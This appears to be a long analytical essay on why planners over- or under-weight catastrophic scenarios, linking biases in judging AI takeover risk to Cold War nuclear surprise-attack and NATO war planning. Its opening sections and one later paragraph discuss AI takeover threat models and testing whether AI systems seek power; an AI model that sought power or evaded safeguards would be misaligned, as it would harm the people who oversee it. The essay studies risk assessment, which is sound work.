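Other pressures keep people from taking dramatic scenarios seriously enough. The economist Thomas Schelling described one in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why the Japanese attack of 1941 surprised the United States. He warned that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A possibility they have not studied looks strange and therefore seems unlikely, so they never study it.

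For an official who has never thought about AI takeover, Schelling's warning is a reason not to dismiss it as science fiction. A researcher who has studied takeover for ten years should apply the same warning to the scenarios that still seem strange, such as a slow loss of political influence or a war over control of computer chips. Schelling's argument therefore doesn't support either side in general, because how it applies depends on what a particular group of planners is used to.

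Experience can limit the imagination in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study by Robert Kates in which recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers of flood-plain land thought worth worrying about. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem" and see it as a serious obstacle to estimating the harm AI could do. No AI system has seized power, so this habit would lead people to neglect takeover, along with every other catastrophe that has not yet happened.

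Carpenter and colleagues want one team to invent detailed catastrophes and a separate team, with insurers' skills, to estimate their probability and cost. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The detail lets an insurer work out which of the affected buildings and workers it covers. Keeping the teams independent is a sensible response to the conjunction experiments, since people who have just made a story vivid may be especially poor judges of how likely it is. But the doctors' results suggest that the second team would also need to multiply the probabilities on paper.

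### From the experiments to AI

The table separates the experimental findings from what one would have to infer about AI.

| Possible cause | Tested outside AI | Inferred about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Memorable examples distort judgements of frequency, and imagining an outcome can make it seem likelier | Famous takeover stories make takeover seem likelier |
| Conjunction | Experts overestimate sequences of events in their own field | People overestimate detailed threat models |
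| Missing branches | People barely notice causes removed from a diagram | Readers overlook catastrophes missing from lists of AI risks |
| Clear culprits | Adding a motive can make a crime seem likelier | A hostile AI seems likelier than a decline nobody intends |

There is a different kind of evidence for the growth of attention. Barrett and Baum stated their reason in print, which documents the link to AI in their case, but one paper cannot show how often other researchers reason the same way.

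The 2020 survey provides some evidence against the simplest psychological explanation for specialists, that repeated exposure to a scenario makes them think it more likely. If that were so, the much-discussed fast takeover by a single system should have stood out in their estimates, but it did not, and most respondents had lowered their estimate of it since entering the field. They may have started with inflated estimates or learned the counterarguments. Either way, social causes seem more promising for this group, because people can keep writing about a famous scenario after they have stopped thinking it is the most likely one.

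Researchers could test the psychological causes by randomly assigning AI specialists to read a detailed takeover story, an equally detailed account of gradual decline, or neither, and then asking everyone for the probability of each type of catastrophe. If each story raised only the estimate for the type it described, availability would be a plausible cause. If the takeover story had a much larger effect than the other, something about takeover itself, such as its clear villain, would be the better explanation. A fourth group could list as many routes to each catastrophe as possible before giving estimates, which would help show whether the readers had been misled or had learned of a possibility they had missed.

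## How Cold War planners came to focus on surprise nuclear attack

Like people who study AI catastrophe today, American planners in the 1950s had to prepare for a disaster that had never happened. In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) writes that two scenarios dominated American nuclear strategy during the Cold War: a Soviet attack on Western Europe that turned nuclear, and a surprise Soviet nuclear attack on the United States. Planners relied more on the surprise attack when they argued for a larger arsenal of long-range nuclear weapons. Former Soviet officials have since described their thinking at the time, so researchers can compare it with this scenario.

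### The moment of maximum danger

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, much sooner than American intelligence had expected. Intelligence officials then tried to predict the "moment of maximum danger", when Soviet leaders would think themselves strong enough for a surprise attack. Connelly, Fay and colleagues (2012), in *'General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have'*, trace this and later American attempts to foresee a nuclear war. The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013), a summary of their article, reports that many strategists thought communist ideology made an attack nearly inevitable, which left its timing as the main question for them.

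In 1950 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up an Office of National Estimates, whose job, according to *Beacon and Warning* (2018), was to anticipate events as well as analyse them. That year the CIA foresaw neither North Korea's invasion of the South nor China's entry into the war. Alarmed officials came to believe that the moment of danger was much closer than they had thought. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, put it eight months away, and he and others talked of attacking the Soviet Union first. The government chose a massive military buildup instead.

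Although the Korean War was good evidence that the CIA could miss an attack, it was weak evidence that Moscow would risk atomic war with the United States. American airmen may also have assumed that Soviet commanders thought as they did. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes air power theorists who saw a great advantage in attacking first, since no defence could stop every bomber. One general advised attacking first to avoid being attacked.

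In 1953 President Eisenhower had three teams of experts argue for competing long-term strategies, an exercise called the Solarium Project. He largely ruled out starting a preventive war, saying that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. American strategy gradually shifted towards building a nuclear force that could survive an attack and retaliate.

### Bombers on the ground

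The Air Force had already asked RAND, a research organization it sponsored, to study how its bombers would fare under atomic attack. Work began in 1951, and Vandenberg had it sped up in 1952. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) started from the Air Force's existing plan for 1956, under which most of the bombers would wait at 30 bases in the United States and move in wartime to about 70 bases overseas. The main bomber, the B-47, had a combat radius of about 1,750 nautical miles, but the Soviet industrial heartland was at least 3,300 nautical miles from the American bases.

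Albert Wohlstetter's team tested this plan against an enemy that attacked the bombers during their mission. Closeness to the Soviet Union then became a weakness, and the team expected most of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground. Refuelling in the air would let bombers fly from the United States, but it would cost so much that the country could afford far less striking power. The team preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and have them stop briefly overseas for fuel.

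The scenario was useful because it exposed the plan's assumption that the bombers would still exist when the country needed them. The remedy also suited many kinds of war. But the study doesn't deserve all the credit for the change, since Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged that the Air Force was already adopting refuelling bases for some of its bombers.

Missiles made the problem worse. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that the defences planned for the 1950s would be useless against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning. For *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the second phase of the work, RAND researchers plotted many possible attacks on maps, allowing for winds, aircraft ranges and gaps in radar coverage. The table shows four of them. The Distant Early Warning line was a chain of radars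 across the far north of the continent.

| Simulated Soviet attack | Warning | Effect on US bombers and tankers |
|---|---|---|
| 1956: 148 bombers, avoiding radar | About 30 minutes on average | 95% lost |
| 1961: 500 bombers, crossing the Distant Early Warning line | Over 4 hours on average | Most survive, but only 12% take off ready for combat |
| 1961: 300 bombers, flying around the line | Under an hour at most bases | Just over 30% survive if none are on alert |
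| 1961: 250 missiles | Minutes | About 70% damaged, even with a third of the force on 15-minute alert |

The researchers based their figures for Soviet forces on intelligence estimates and generally set them lower. The results were alarming mainly because the researchers let the enemy choose sensible tactics. Official war games had been more reassuring, but RAND complained that the Soviet bombers in them often flew straight into American defences and gave plenty of warning.

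RAND had much less evidence about Soviet intentions. It pointed to an American staff conference in November 1941, where officers judged a Japanese attack improbable because the risks to Japan were too great. Japanese leaders had put their chances of success at Pearl Harbor at about 60–40 or 40–60, and went ahead. Like Schelling's warning about unfamiliar dangers, this example was a good reason to protect the bombers, but it gave little indication of how likely a Soviet attack was.

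RAND also argued that a large but unprotected American force could give the Soviet Union a motive to strike first, because it could win only by doing so. In a later article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror", Wohlstetter suggested that Moscow might attack if it faced defeat in a smaller war, revolt in its satellite states or an American attack. Michaels objects that Wohlstetter never explained how a nuclear war would help Moscow in the first two cases.

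RAND recommended about fifty measures, including better radar coverage to the south, faster evacuation, spare airfields and shelters for aircraft. Together they would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence, so even a planner who thought a surprise attack very unlikely could support them.

Vulnerability studies could also serve a military service's own interests. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, won responsibility for the national nuclear war plan in 1960. Its simulations then found new weaknesses in the Navy's aircraft carriers and missile submarines, which helped the case for buying more bombers.

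### Kahn's remote possibilities

Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, became famous for describing in detail how nuclear wars might start and unfold. Military officers sometimes asked what civilians like him could know about the subject. Kahn asked one critic how many thermonuclear wars he had fought recently. Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official, gave a general a similar reply, which Connelly and colleagues used as the title of their paper.

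Kahn accepted that most analysts could hardly imagine even an irrational leader starting a nuclear war. But he had once told colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and the result seemed too implausible. He concluded that a remote scenario was not necessarily implausible.

Like Schelling's warning, this applies equally to other dangers, such as accidental war. Michaels adds that leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons in every war and crisis since 1945, and the writer of a scenario should explain what would change their minds. If the scenario assumes an irrational enemy, the writer must also explain why buying another weapon would deter that enemy.

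Kahn is relevant to surprise attack mainly for how he ranked dangers, since it is hard to trace any particular weapon to his scenarios. He called deterring an attack on the United States itself "Type 1" deterrence. American strategists thought they needed this before they could credibly promise to defend Europe, which helped keep surprise attack at the centre of their planning.

### A first strike on American missiles

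The scenario returned in a new form in 1969, when President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, used it to argue for Safeguard, a system for shooting down missiles aimed at American missile silos. In this version, the Soviet Union destroys America's land-based missiles, along with bombers on the ground and submarines in port. It then threatens to destroy American cities unless the United States agrees to a ceasefire.

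Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official, and the physicist Edward Teller promoted the scenario during the 1970s. Their case grew stronger when the Soviet Union began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile, because one missile could then threaten several silos. Supporters used the scenario to oppose arms control measures and to argue for the MX, a new missile meant to survive an attack.

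Critics had strong technical replies. Land-based missiles carried less than 20 percent of the American warheads that could reach the Soviet Union, and by Nitze's own estimate, 2,000 warheads on submarines would survive a first strike. The attack would kill between 2 and 20 million Americans at once, so Soviet leaders could not count on an American president to hold back from retaliating.

Supporters answered that Soviet civil defence would keep losses from retaliation tolerable. A 1977 American government study estimated that three days of evacuation could limit Soviet deaths to below 20 million. But evacuating the cities for three days would have warned the United States, so the attack would no longer have been a surprise.

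Michaels argues that both sides debated how the Soviet Union could attack but neglected why it would. In Nitze's scenario, Moscow demanded that the United States leave Europe. Teller imagined Moscow confining American influence to the western hemisphere or even to English-speaking North America. Neither explained why Soviet leaders would expect such demands to work after killing millions of Americans. A 1982 draft briefing for President Reagan said there was "no way of predicting how such an attack might come to pass".

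Michaels wants the writers of such scenarios to answer four questions:

- What does the attacker want, and why would nuclear weapons be a better way to get it than the alternatives?
- What has changed to make leaders abandon their long-standing reluctance to use them?
- Who can order the attack, and how would they reach the decision?
- What do they expect the world to look like afterwards?

These are good questions, but Michaels slightly overstates how far critics ignored them. He quotes the political scientist Glenn Snyder asking, "Why would the Soviets want to attack the United States, anyway?" Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary, said that only madmen would take such a gamble. But supporters of new weapons could keep arguing for them without answering the question of motive.

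Some officials prepared for the scenario without finding it convincing. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, said he always found it hard to believe but thought the military had a professional duty to consider it. He worried more that Soviet leaders might misjudge American intentions during a crisis and strike first.

### What Soviet officials said later

As the Soviet Union was collapsing, John Hines, an American specialist on its military, began interviewing its former officers, weapons designers and officials. He led a study for BDM, a Pentagon contractor, completed in 1995. The National Security Archive published it in Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). The BDM team concluded that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and had underestimated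 how much nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders.

Nearly all the Soviet interviewees had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. They had noticed that American missile silos were close together and poorly protected by Soviet standards, and concluded that the missiles must be meant for a first strike. Nitze's side feared that the same vulnerability would tempt the Soviet Union to attack.

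Soviet leaders apparently did not expect to gain from a nuclear war. A 1968 Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win one even by striking first. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) includes General Andrian Danilevich's account of a 1972 exercise in which an imaginary American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens. When aides asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to press a button to retaliate, his hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked whether it was really an exercise.

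The interviewees also attributed the missile numbers that had alarmed Americans to defence manufacturers, which they said had pushed for more weapons than the armed forces wanted, partly to keep factories running. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not persuaded that the industry had so much influence.

But the Soviet military did plan for preemption, attacking an enemy that seems about to attack. In the 1960s its commanders doubted that enough of their own missiles would survive an American strike to retaliate. They also remembered Germany's surprise invasion in 1941. Political leaders later moved away from preemption, and Brezhnev renounced it around 1980. Hines thinks the military never completely gave up the option, though. American war plans included preemption too.

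The Wilson Quarterly probably goes too far in reporting that, once Soviet archives opened, scholars learned there had never been any plans for a surprise attack on the United States. Danilevich told Hines that some plans and exercises included a first strike, although political leaders never discussed launching one. Maloney (2015), in *Dangerously Straining the System*, cites another Soviet general, Matvei Burlakov, who said that in the 1980s the plan was to strike first with nuclear weapons when tensions began to rise in a crisis.

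Retired officers may misremember or want to appear peaceful, and Hines could not get useful access to the relevant post-1960 defence archives. Even so, the interviews are better evidence about Soviet motives than anything the American planners cited. They suggest that an attack out of the blue was much less likely than an attack by frightened leaders who thought they were about to be attacked themselves.

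### Crises and false alarms

The main danger in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was that each side would respond to the other until neither could stop. The crisis is the best-documented example of this danger, which received little attention in surprise-attack scenarios. It began when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Soviet side seemed determined to press on, and some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb and invade the island. One adviser, Theodore Sorensen, recalled that Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Yet according to a former Soviet general whom Michaels quotes, Soviet political leaders did not consider a preemptive strike even then.

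American officials had studied this kind of escalation. In 1961, Schelling ran war games about a crisis over Berlin and found it extremely difficult to keep the crisis going, because the players kept calming it down. The Cuban missile crisis a year later became much more dangerous than the games, though it too ended without nuclear war.

False alarms were a separate problem, because the less likely a surprise attack is, the more likely any given warning is to be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the warning system detects every attack but also produces a serious false alarm every two years on average. Only about 1 alarm in 500 would then be real.

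The RAND researchers expected warnings to be ambiguous and wrote that the country could "hardly afford a mistaken reaction". They wanted small responses to weak warnings, and bombers that could survive an attack and retaliate. This approach reduces the danger from false alarms because leaders with a protected force do not have to act immediately.

Other preparations for surprise attack made a mistaken war more likely. Some critics of the first-strike scenario pointed out that the United States could save its missiles by launching them on warning, but launching on a false warning would start the war. Soviet engineers designed a system called Dead Hand. Once leaders had activated it in a crisis, it would order a retaliatory launch if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear explosion. Hines's sources disagreed about whether the military ever deployed it. Danilevich said the Soviets had considered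 automatic triggers too dangerous and unreliable.

### A disaster that preparation may have prevented

Planners may have been right to focus on a surprise attack even though the Soviet Union never launched one. Protecting the bombers may have prevented an attack by convincing Soviet leaders that they could not win, as planners intended. The 1968 Soviet study fits this explanation well, since it found that even a first strike would not bring victory. Planners in the 1950s also could not interview Soviet generals, and being wrong about them could have led to millions of deaths.

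The historical record can be of little help in judging who was right about the risk of surprise attack. In an invented example, one person thinks an unprotected United States would have faced a 2 percent chance of surprise attack each year, and that protection cut this to 0.1 percent. Another thinks the chance was 0.1 percent with or without protection. Both would put the chance of 40 protected years without an attack at 96 percent, so those years give no reason to prefer either view.

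Years without good protection are more informative. RAND thought a well-designed attack in 1956 would very probably destroy almost all of America's nuclear forces before they took off, yet no attack came. Five years of such vulnerability without an attack would favour the second person by about 1.1 to 1, which is only weak evidence, like the few years so far without an AI catastrophe.

Connelly and colleagues concede that imagining nuclear war had many bad effects, including a huge arsenal kept ready to fire at short notice. But they argue that it also taught leaders that nuclear war was unthinkable, and that anticipating the future did perhaps even more than the lessons of history to keep the peace. For example, after one war game about Berlin, American officials realized that they would not be willing to go to war over the city. Brezhnev's reaction to the 1972 exercise suggests that scenarios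 could frighten Soviet leaders too. Their argument is plausible but hard to test, because those leaders had other reasons to fear nuclear war.

RAND's cheap measures to help bombers survive are the easiest preparations to justify. They would have helped in a surprise attack, and also in a crisis, because the Soviet Union would have had less to gain from striking first. The case for Safeguard and the MX is weaker, because enough submarines would have survived to devastate the Soviet Union without either. The planners could therefore have been right to take surprise attack seriously in 1954 even if much of what their successors wanted to buy because of it was unnecessary.

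People who prepare for a sudden AI takeover could face the same problem. If AI companies adopt strong safeguards and no takeover happens, supporters will credit the safeguards and sceptics will say there was never much danger. Testing whether AI systems seek power when safeguards are absent would be more informative, if researchers could do it safely.

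## How planners used and questioned a standard war in Europe

The other scenario that dominated American strategy in the Cold War was an attack on Western Europe by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Planners used it to work out how many divisions, tanks and aircraft they needed. It was a planning scenario, which officials adopted as the test their forces and budgets had to pass. *NATO Force Planning without the Soviet Threat* (Greenwood and Johnson, 1992) describes the version that the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) long used. In this version, the Warsaw Pact sends 90 to 100 divisions into the Central Region, which was mainly West Germany. It starts by bombing airfields, nuclear facilities and command posts, and NATO has no more than 14 days' warning.

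The attack never came, so nobody can compare the scenario with a real war. But analysts recorded in detail how they derived a budget from it, and by the late 1980s some of them were explaining why the standard version was misleading.

### From a scenario to a budget

Planners first needed a common measure for the two armies, because divisions varied in size and equipment. From the early 1970s the Pentagon scored weapons for qualities such as firepower and mobility, and expressed a force's total score as a number of American armoured divisions. Thomson (1988) counted 34 NATO and 57 Warsaw Pact divisions in the region in peacetime in *An Unfavorable Situation*. These forces equalled 27 and 40 American divisions on the Pentagon's scale, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1 in the Pact's favour.

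Planners then needed a rule for how large a ratio was dangerous. Many believed that an attacker needed three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Davis (1988), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance*, shows how a much smaller overall advantage could produce that ratio. Suppose that 40 NATO and 60 Pact divisions are spread evenly over eight sectors, so that 5 NATO divisions face 7.5 Pact divisions in each. If the Pact moves 20 divisions from quiet sectors into two others, it outnumbers NATO by 17.5 to 5, or 3.5 to 1, in both, unless NATO notices and responds.

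Reasoning like this made 1.5 to 1 the usual danger threshold for the whole front. Thomson calls the origins of such numbers "murky and dubious". Davis noticed that optimists had raised the threshold to 2 to 1 since the early 1970s, although the principles of warfare had not changed.

The last step was to compare ways of lowering the ratio. Lussier (1988), in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, did this for Congress, with costs in 1989 dollars up to 2008:

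- Ditches and other barriers along the border between the two Germanies would cost up to $5 billion. They might lower the ratio by 20 percent on the tenth day after the Pact mobilized.
- Better tanks, helicopters and rocket launchers for American units would cost about $48 billion and lower the ratio by 2 percent.
- One more American division would cost about $41 billion and also lower the ratio by 2 percent.
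- Weapons for striking Pact reinforcements far behind the front would cost about $50 billion, and would probably not help before the end of the 1990s.

The barriers look like a bargain, although they would have emphasized the division of Germany, which was politically awkward. They would have helped most in the first days after mobilization, so a planner who expected both sides to spend two months preparing would have had much less reason to dig ditches. The choice of scenario therefore affected what seemed worth buying.

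### What a few days were worth

Lussier made that comparison with a middle set of assumptions, one of three in the study.

| Assumption or result | Favourable to NATO | Middle | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's delay in responding | None | 4 days | 7 days |
| France fights for NATO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poland and Czechoslovakia fight for the Pact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time to prepare the least ready Soviet divisions | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | 25 days |
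| Ratio of Pact to NATO forces | Never above 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.7 after the first 15 days | Above 3.7 on day 2, and always above 1.7 |

Experts' estimates of the force ratio NATO could withstand ranged from 1.2 to 2.0. Assessments of its position therefore ranged from strong to bleak, even with the same number of peacetime divisions.

Thomson described what might happen in the fighting, based on years of simulations.

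| Preparation before the attack | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Pact 5 days, NATO 1 day | Decisive NATO defeat, perhaps within a week |
| Pact 10 days, NATO 5 days | NATO loses 100 to 200 km of the north in a few weeks |
| The same, after months of quiet training by the Pact | NATO's defences may collapse completely |
| About three weeks on both sides | A slow war of attrition is possible |

Two more days might have saved NATO in the first case. Its troops would have reached their positions, American aircraft would have been arriving, and the Pact would have had few reinforcements nearby.

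Thomson explained this sensitivity by comparing spare divisions, those left over after each side had covered the front. NATO had to defend about 650 km, and a division could hold about 30 km, so NATO needed roughly 22 divisions just to form a line. In the second case, the Pact would start with the equivalent of 42 divisions and NATO with 25 to 30. Although the overall ratio would be only 1.4 to 1.7 to 1, the Pact would have 20 spare divisions and NATO only 3 to 8, which it would need to fill gaps. If five divisions arrived late, NATO could lose most of its reserve.

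These numbers of days were not based on evidence about Soviet plans, which Thomson acknowledged the West did not know. He also wrote that it was nearly impossible to start a war in Central Europe in political war games, and that any story about how one might begin was easy to ridicule. Most analysts therefore assumed a number of days without addressing why the Pact would attack. The promoters of the first-strike scenario had not explained why an attack would happen either.

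Larson's *Force Planning Scenarios, 1945–2016* is a RAND history of planning for American ground forces. Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019), in *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*, draw several lessons from it. One is that assumptions about warning time, how many wars happen at once and how the enemy fights can make "massive differences" to the forces that planners say they need. Another is that people often fail to notice how much these estimates depend on the assumptions.

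Some academics were much more optimistic than Thomson. Barry Posen, for example, gave NATO's units 50 percent more credit because they had more support troops, and assumed that Soviet reserve divisions would be slow to get ready. Thomson replied that almost any model would favour NATO with inputs like these. That was probably true, but it doesn't show that Posen's inputs were wrong. Davis, who was closer to Thomson on the overall balance, complained that officials had long assumed the Soviet Union would mobilize far faster than NATO. He knew of no careful study in which the same experts had judged both sides by the same standards.

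### Wars that the big war was supposed to cover

American forces also had to be ready for wars outside Europe. According to Troxell, in *Force Planning in an Era of Uncertainty* (1997), Cold War planners treated these as "lesser-included" requirements, meaning smaller contingencies that they assumed they had covered by preparing for the largest one. On this view, an army that could stop 90 divisions in Germany could also handle anything smaller.

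The assumption holds if the smaller war needs the same kinds of forces in smaller numbers, and if fighting it leaves enough for the big one. Korea suggests that a war can involve fewer divisions than the planning scenario and still last far longer. It is an imperfect test, because the war began in 1950, before NATO had settled on its standard scenario, but American planners were already thinking mainly about a general war with the Soviet Union. The Army had ten divisions when the war began and had to double that number. *Davy Crockett and the Boy Scouts*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the Defense Department's system for managing its forces failed to account for a long war in Korea. After 1951 the American-led command could not gain an advantage on the battlefield, and the United States considered escalating.

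Vietnam is a better test because a war in Europe was by then firmly the standard case. More than 500,000 American troops were in Vietnam by 1968. The Army had equipped and trained itself mainly to fight Soviet tank formations, and its opponents in Vietnam avoided that kind of battle whenever they could. President Johnson declined to call up most of the reserves, so the Army took experienced officers and sergeants from its units in Germany. Fighting the lesser war therefore weakened the forces meant for a war in Europe, and the United States was lucky that no one attacked them.

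A defender of the planners could answer that much of what they bought for a war in Europe was also useful in Vietnam. The United States kept half a million troops supplied across the Pacific for years, which few countries could have done. Its failure was largely political, and an army designed for Vietnam might have failed too. This is a fair reply about equipment, but it doesn't account for the damage to the units in Germany.

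Later operations had the same effect on a smaller scale. RAND's *Bettering the Balance* reports that long peacekeeping and humanitarian missions reduced the ability to fight a major war far more than many people realized. Americans were especially unwilling to accept casualties in wars where vital interests were not at stake, so the Army sent large forces to protect its soldiers and intimidate opponents.

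Some contingencies are lesser-included cases, meaning that forces built for a larger threat can also handle them. In 2020 the Center for a New American Security argued that nuclear forces large enough to deter Russia and China could also deter North Korea and Iran. That is plausible, because the same weapons can threaten all four countries, and deterring one country does not use them up.

### Davis's case against the standard case

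Paul Davis was a RAND analyst who had worked in the Pentagon office that made the simple force-ratio method influential. He thought its main conclusions, such as the value of storing equipment in Europe, had been sound, but he objected to treating one scenario as though it were the most likely war.

Davis called the standard case "some bizarre mixture" of optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. Every Eastern European army joins the Soviet attack with enthusiasm, which was probably too pessimistic from NATO's point of view. The case was probably too optimistic in assuming that 16 independent NATO countries, reading ambiguous signals, would all mobilize together without friction. It also assumed that weapons would work as advertised and that nobody would be surprised.

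Planners had a reason for each assumption. Thomson explained that planning for unreliable allies would have meant naming them, and the resulting quarrel could have split NATO. He also assumed that the Eastern Europeans would fight, because Soviet leaders who doubted them would probably not attack. Together, though, the assumptions described a war that few planners would have predicted.

Davis proposed exploring many scenarios rather than replacing the standard case with a true best estimate. He thought any such estimate would be very poor because the result depended on scores of uncertain factors, which he sorted into four groups.

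| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political and military setting | How quickly each ally mobilizes; whether there is a war elsewhere |
| Strategy and tactics | Soviet deception; where and how NATO defends |
| Forces | Number of divisions; training; days of supplies |
| Technical factors | Loss rates; effectiveness of helicopters; how far a division can stretch before the enemy breaks through |

Davis listed more than 20 factors as illustrations. Twenty factors with only two possible values each would give more than a million scenarios.

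Davis found that the factors made too much difference for planners to ignore. Changing only the assumed loss rates could turn a Pact victory into a successful NATO defence, even within the range he considered highly plausible from past wars. The highest rate in that range was at least twice the lowest, and probably three times.

Davis began his briefings to officials with a scenario in which NATO held the border, and explained why it was believable. He then changed a detail or two. If some allies mobilized late, an American corps was delayed, or a Soviet air strike went well, NATO quickly lost. Next he took a scenario that favored the Soviet Union and did the same from the viewpoint of a cautious Soviet planner. If Warsaw Pact troops fought 25 percent less effectively than expected, or NATO correctly guessed where they would attack, the Pact's victory became a disaster.

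Even the value of a weapon depended on the scenario. A system for attacking Pact troops on their way to the front could be very useful if both sides were racing to deploy, but much less useful if the troops had arrived weeks earlier. This is a problem for a method like Lussier's, which ranks purchases by their effect under one set of assumptions.

Davis reported that NATO did well less than half the time in his simulations, but added that he did not know what "half the time" meant. Nobody knew how likely each case was, so counting victories could not give the probability of winning.

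To keep the number of cases manageable, Davis drew a fault tree of the ways NATO could lose. Many scenarios lead to the same failure. A late ally, a delayed American corps or a successful Soviet deception could each leave a gap in the front with no reserves to fill it. Planners could then look for the cheapest way to block each path to failure. Depending on the path, this meant buying equipment, researching loss rates, changing war plans, running exercises or negotiating a treaty. Several paths had little to do with how well NATO's forces would do in a straightforward battle of attrition, so a planner who compared only the strength of the two armies would have missed them.

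He also recommended drawing a tree for the Soviet side, which led him to his own favourite threat scenario. A Soviet planner would want to avoid attacking prepared defences, which would require surprise. But much of the Soviet army was poorly trained, and getting it ready could take two months or much longer, which would ruin the surprise. In Davis's scenario, Soviet leaders would instead raise the readiness of their reserve units gradually, over many months, after some fundamental change in relations with the West. Once the units were ready, the Soviets would mobilize and attack quickly, while hinting that peace was still possible if NATO did nothing provocative.

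In this scenario, a sudden attack followed months of quiet preparation. Planners who imagined only a surprise attack would have missed those months, when NATO had the most time to respond, while those who imagined only a slow mobilization would have expected NATO to be ready. The third case in Thomson's table was similar and one of the worst for NATO. He estimated that NATO would need the equivalent of 5 to 15 more divisions to withstand it. Davis put more emphasis on arms control, because a treaty restricting large-scale training could have prevented the quiet preparation.

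Davis acknowledged that this was only his favourite scenario, and he did not claim that the plan would work. His method gives an analyst a million cases to choose from, which makes it easy to select the few that support a conclusion, and he warned that the approach could cause "great mischief". A fault tree reduces this danger only if somebody else checks what the analyst left out of the tree.

His own variables also left out the end of the Warsaw Pact, though they covered Eastern European allies that fought badly or refused to help. The Pact dissolved in 1991, less than three years after he published.

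### Two wars in place of one

According to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the Pentagon's 1993 Bottom-Up Review replaced global war with the Soviet Union as the basis for planning. The new test for U.S. forces was two regional wars at about the same time, usually against Iraq and North Korea.

The pairing was at least more varied than a single war in Germany, and there was a good argument for it, since a second enemy might attack if the United States could fight only one war at a time. Troxell reviewed the objections in 1997 and concluded that the two-war standard was a logical and flexible way to organize planning for a country with global commitments. Conetta and Knight (1993), in *Rand's 'New Calculus' and the Impasse of US Defense Restructuring*, complained that planners were still using the logic of the "Central Front". Both views could be right, because a planner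 can change the enemy and still imagine another large armoured invasion.

In 2003 the United States did go to war with Iraq, this time as the invader. It defeated the Iraqi army within weeks and then fought an insurgency for years. Planners had named the right country, but that had not prepared them for the insurgency, which was the hardest part of the war.

Mistakes like this are common. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Great Power War* examined ten wars between great powers since 1815 and found that politicians and planners had relied on poor assumptions in all of them. The sample is somewhat unfair to planners, because governments may be more likely to go to war when they have miscalculated. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, liked to say of America's record since Vietnam in predicting its next war, "We have never once gotten it right." Some of those predictions may have been wrong because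 preparing for a war can help to prevent it.

### The reform of 2002

In 2002, Pentagon officials tried to fix their reliance on a few scenarios by setting up a system later named Support for Strategic Analysis. *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (Fitzsimmons, 2019) reports that they had noticed two problems. Forecasts of military needs rested mainly on the Iraq and North Korea pairing, and each military service used its own scenarios and data to justify its plans. The new system was supposed to give everyone the same scenarios, cover every important kind of mission, and vary the main assumptions within each scenario.

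Analysts were soon spending more time than expected on a few conventional wars. Officials responded by ordering more scenarios about smaller operations. In 2005 they stopped listing alternative assumptions, partly because analysts were not using them. Some participants saw this as giving up on the original purpose. In 2006 officials again ordered more scenarios about small and irregular operations. By 2010 the system included three alternative futures, each with several conflicts spread over a decade.

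The best opportunity to use the new scenarios came in 2011, when the Pentagon had to find at least $400 billion in savings over ten years and decide which missions it could still afford. But the two teams that did the first analyses used existing war plans and data from current operations instead. Senior officials later held a war game with scenarios pieced together from several sources. The same year, the Pentagon's main analytic office stopped producing the most detailed data for the system, partly because its director thought the models had become too complex for anyone to understand.

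Fitzsimmons, who had worked on the system, blames its failure on the demands of detailed simulation as well as poor management. A useful simulation of a war requires details such as the capacity of a particular airport, and collecting them takes time and staff. Organizations with limited staff can study a few wars closely or many wars roughly, and the Pentagon tended to study a few closely. Mazarr and colleagues found that it often took 18 to 24 months to approve a scenario, agree on how American forces would fight and start the detailed analysis. After that much work, few people wanted to question the assumptions or start again with a different war.

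The need for agreement had a similar effect. If the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, planners gave each service part of it in the scenario. If swarms of drones looked like the best way to attack a target but official doctrine did not mention them, planners chose another method. Managers insisted that the scenarios were only starting points for analysis, but the services fought over every assumption because they knew that a scenario could influence their budgets. The starting points often became the conclusions. Mazarr and colleagues call the results "approved solutions" and "fragile point estimates".

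This was essentially the same problem Davis described in 1988, but it arose in a system meant to solve it. Adding more scenarios did not help much, because each one still had a single official version.

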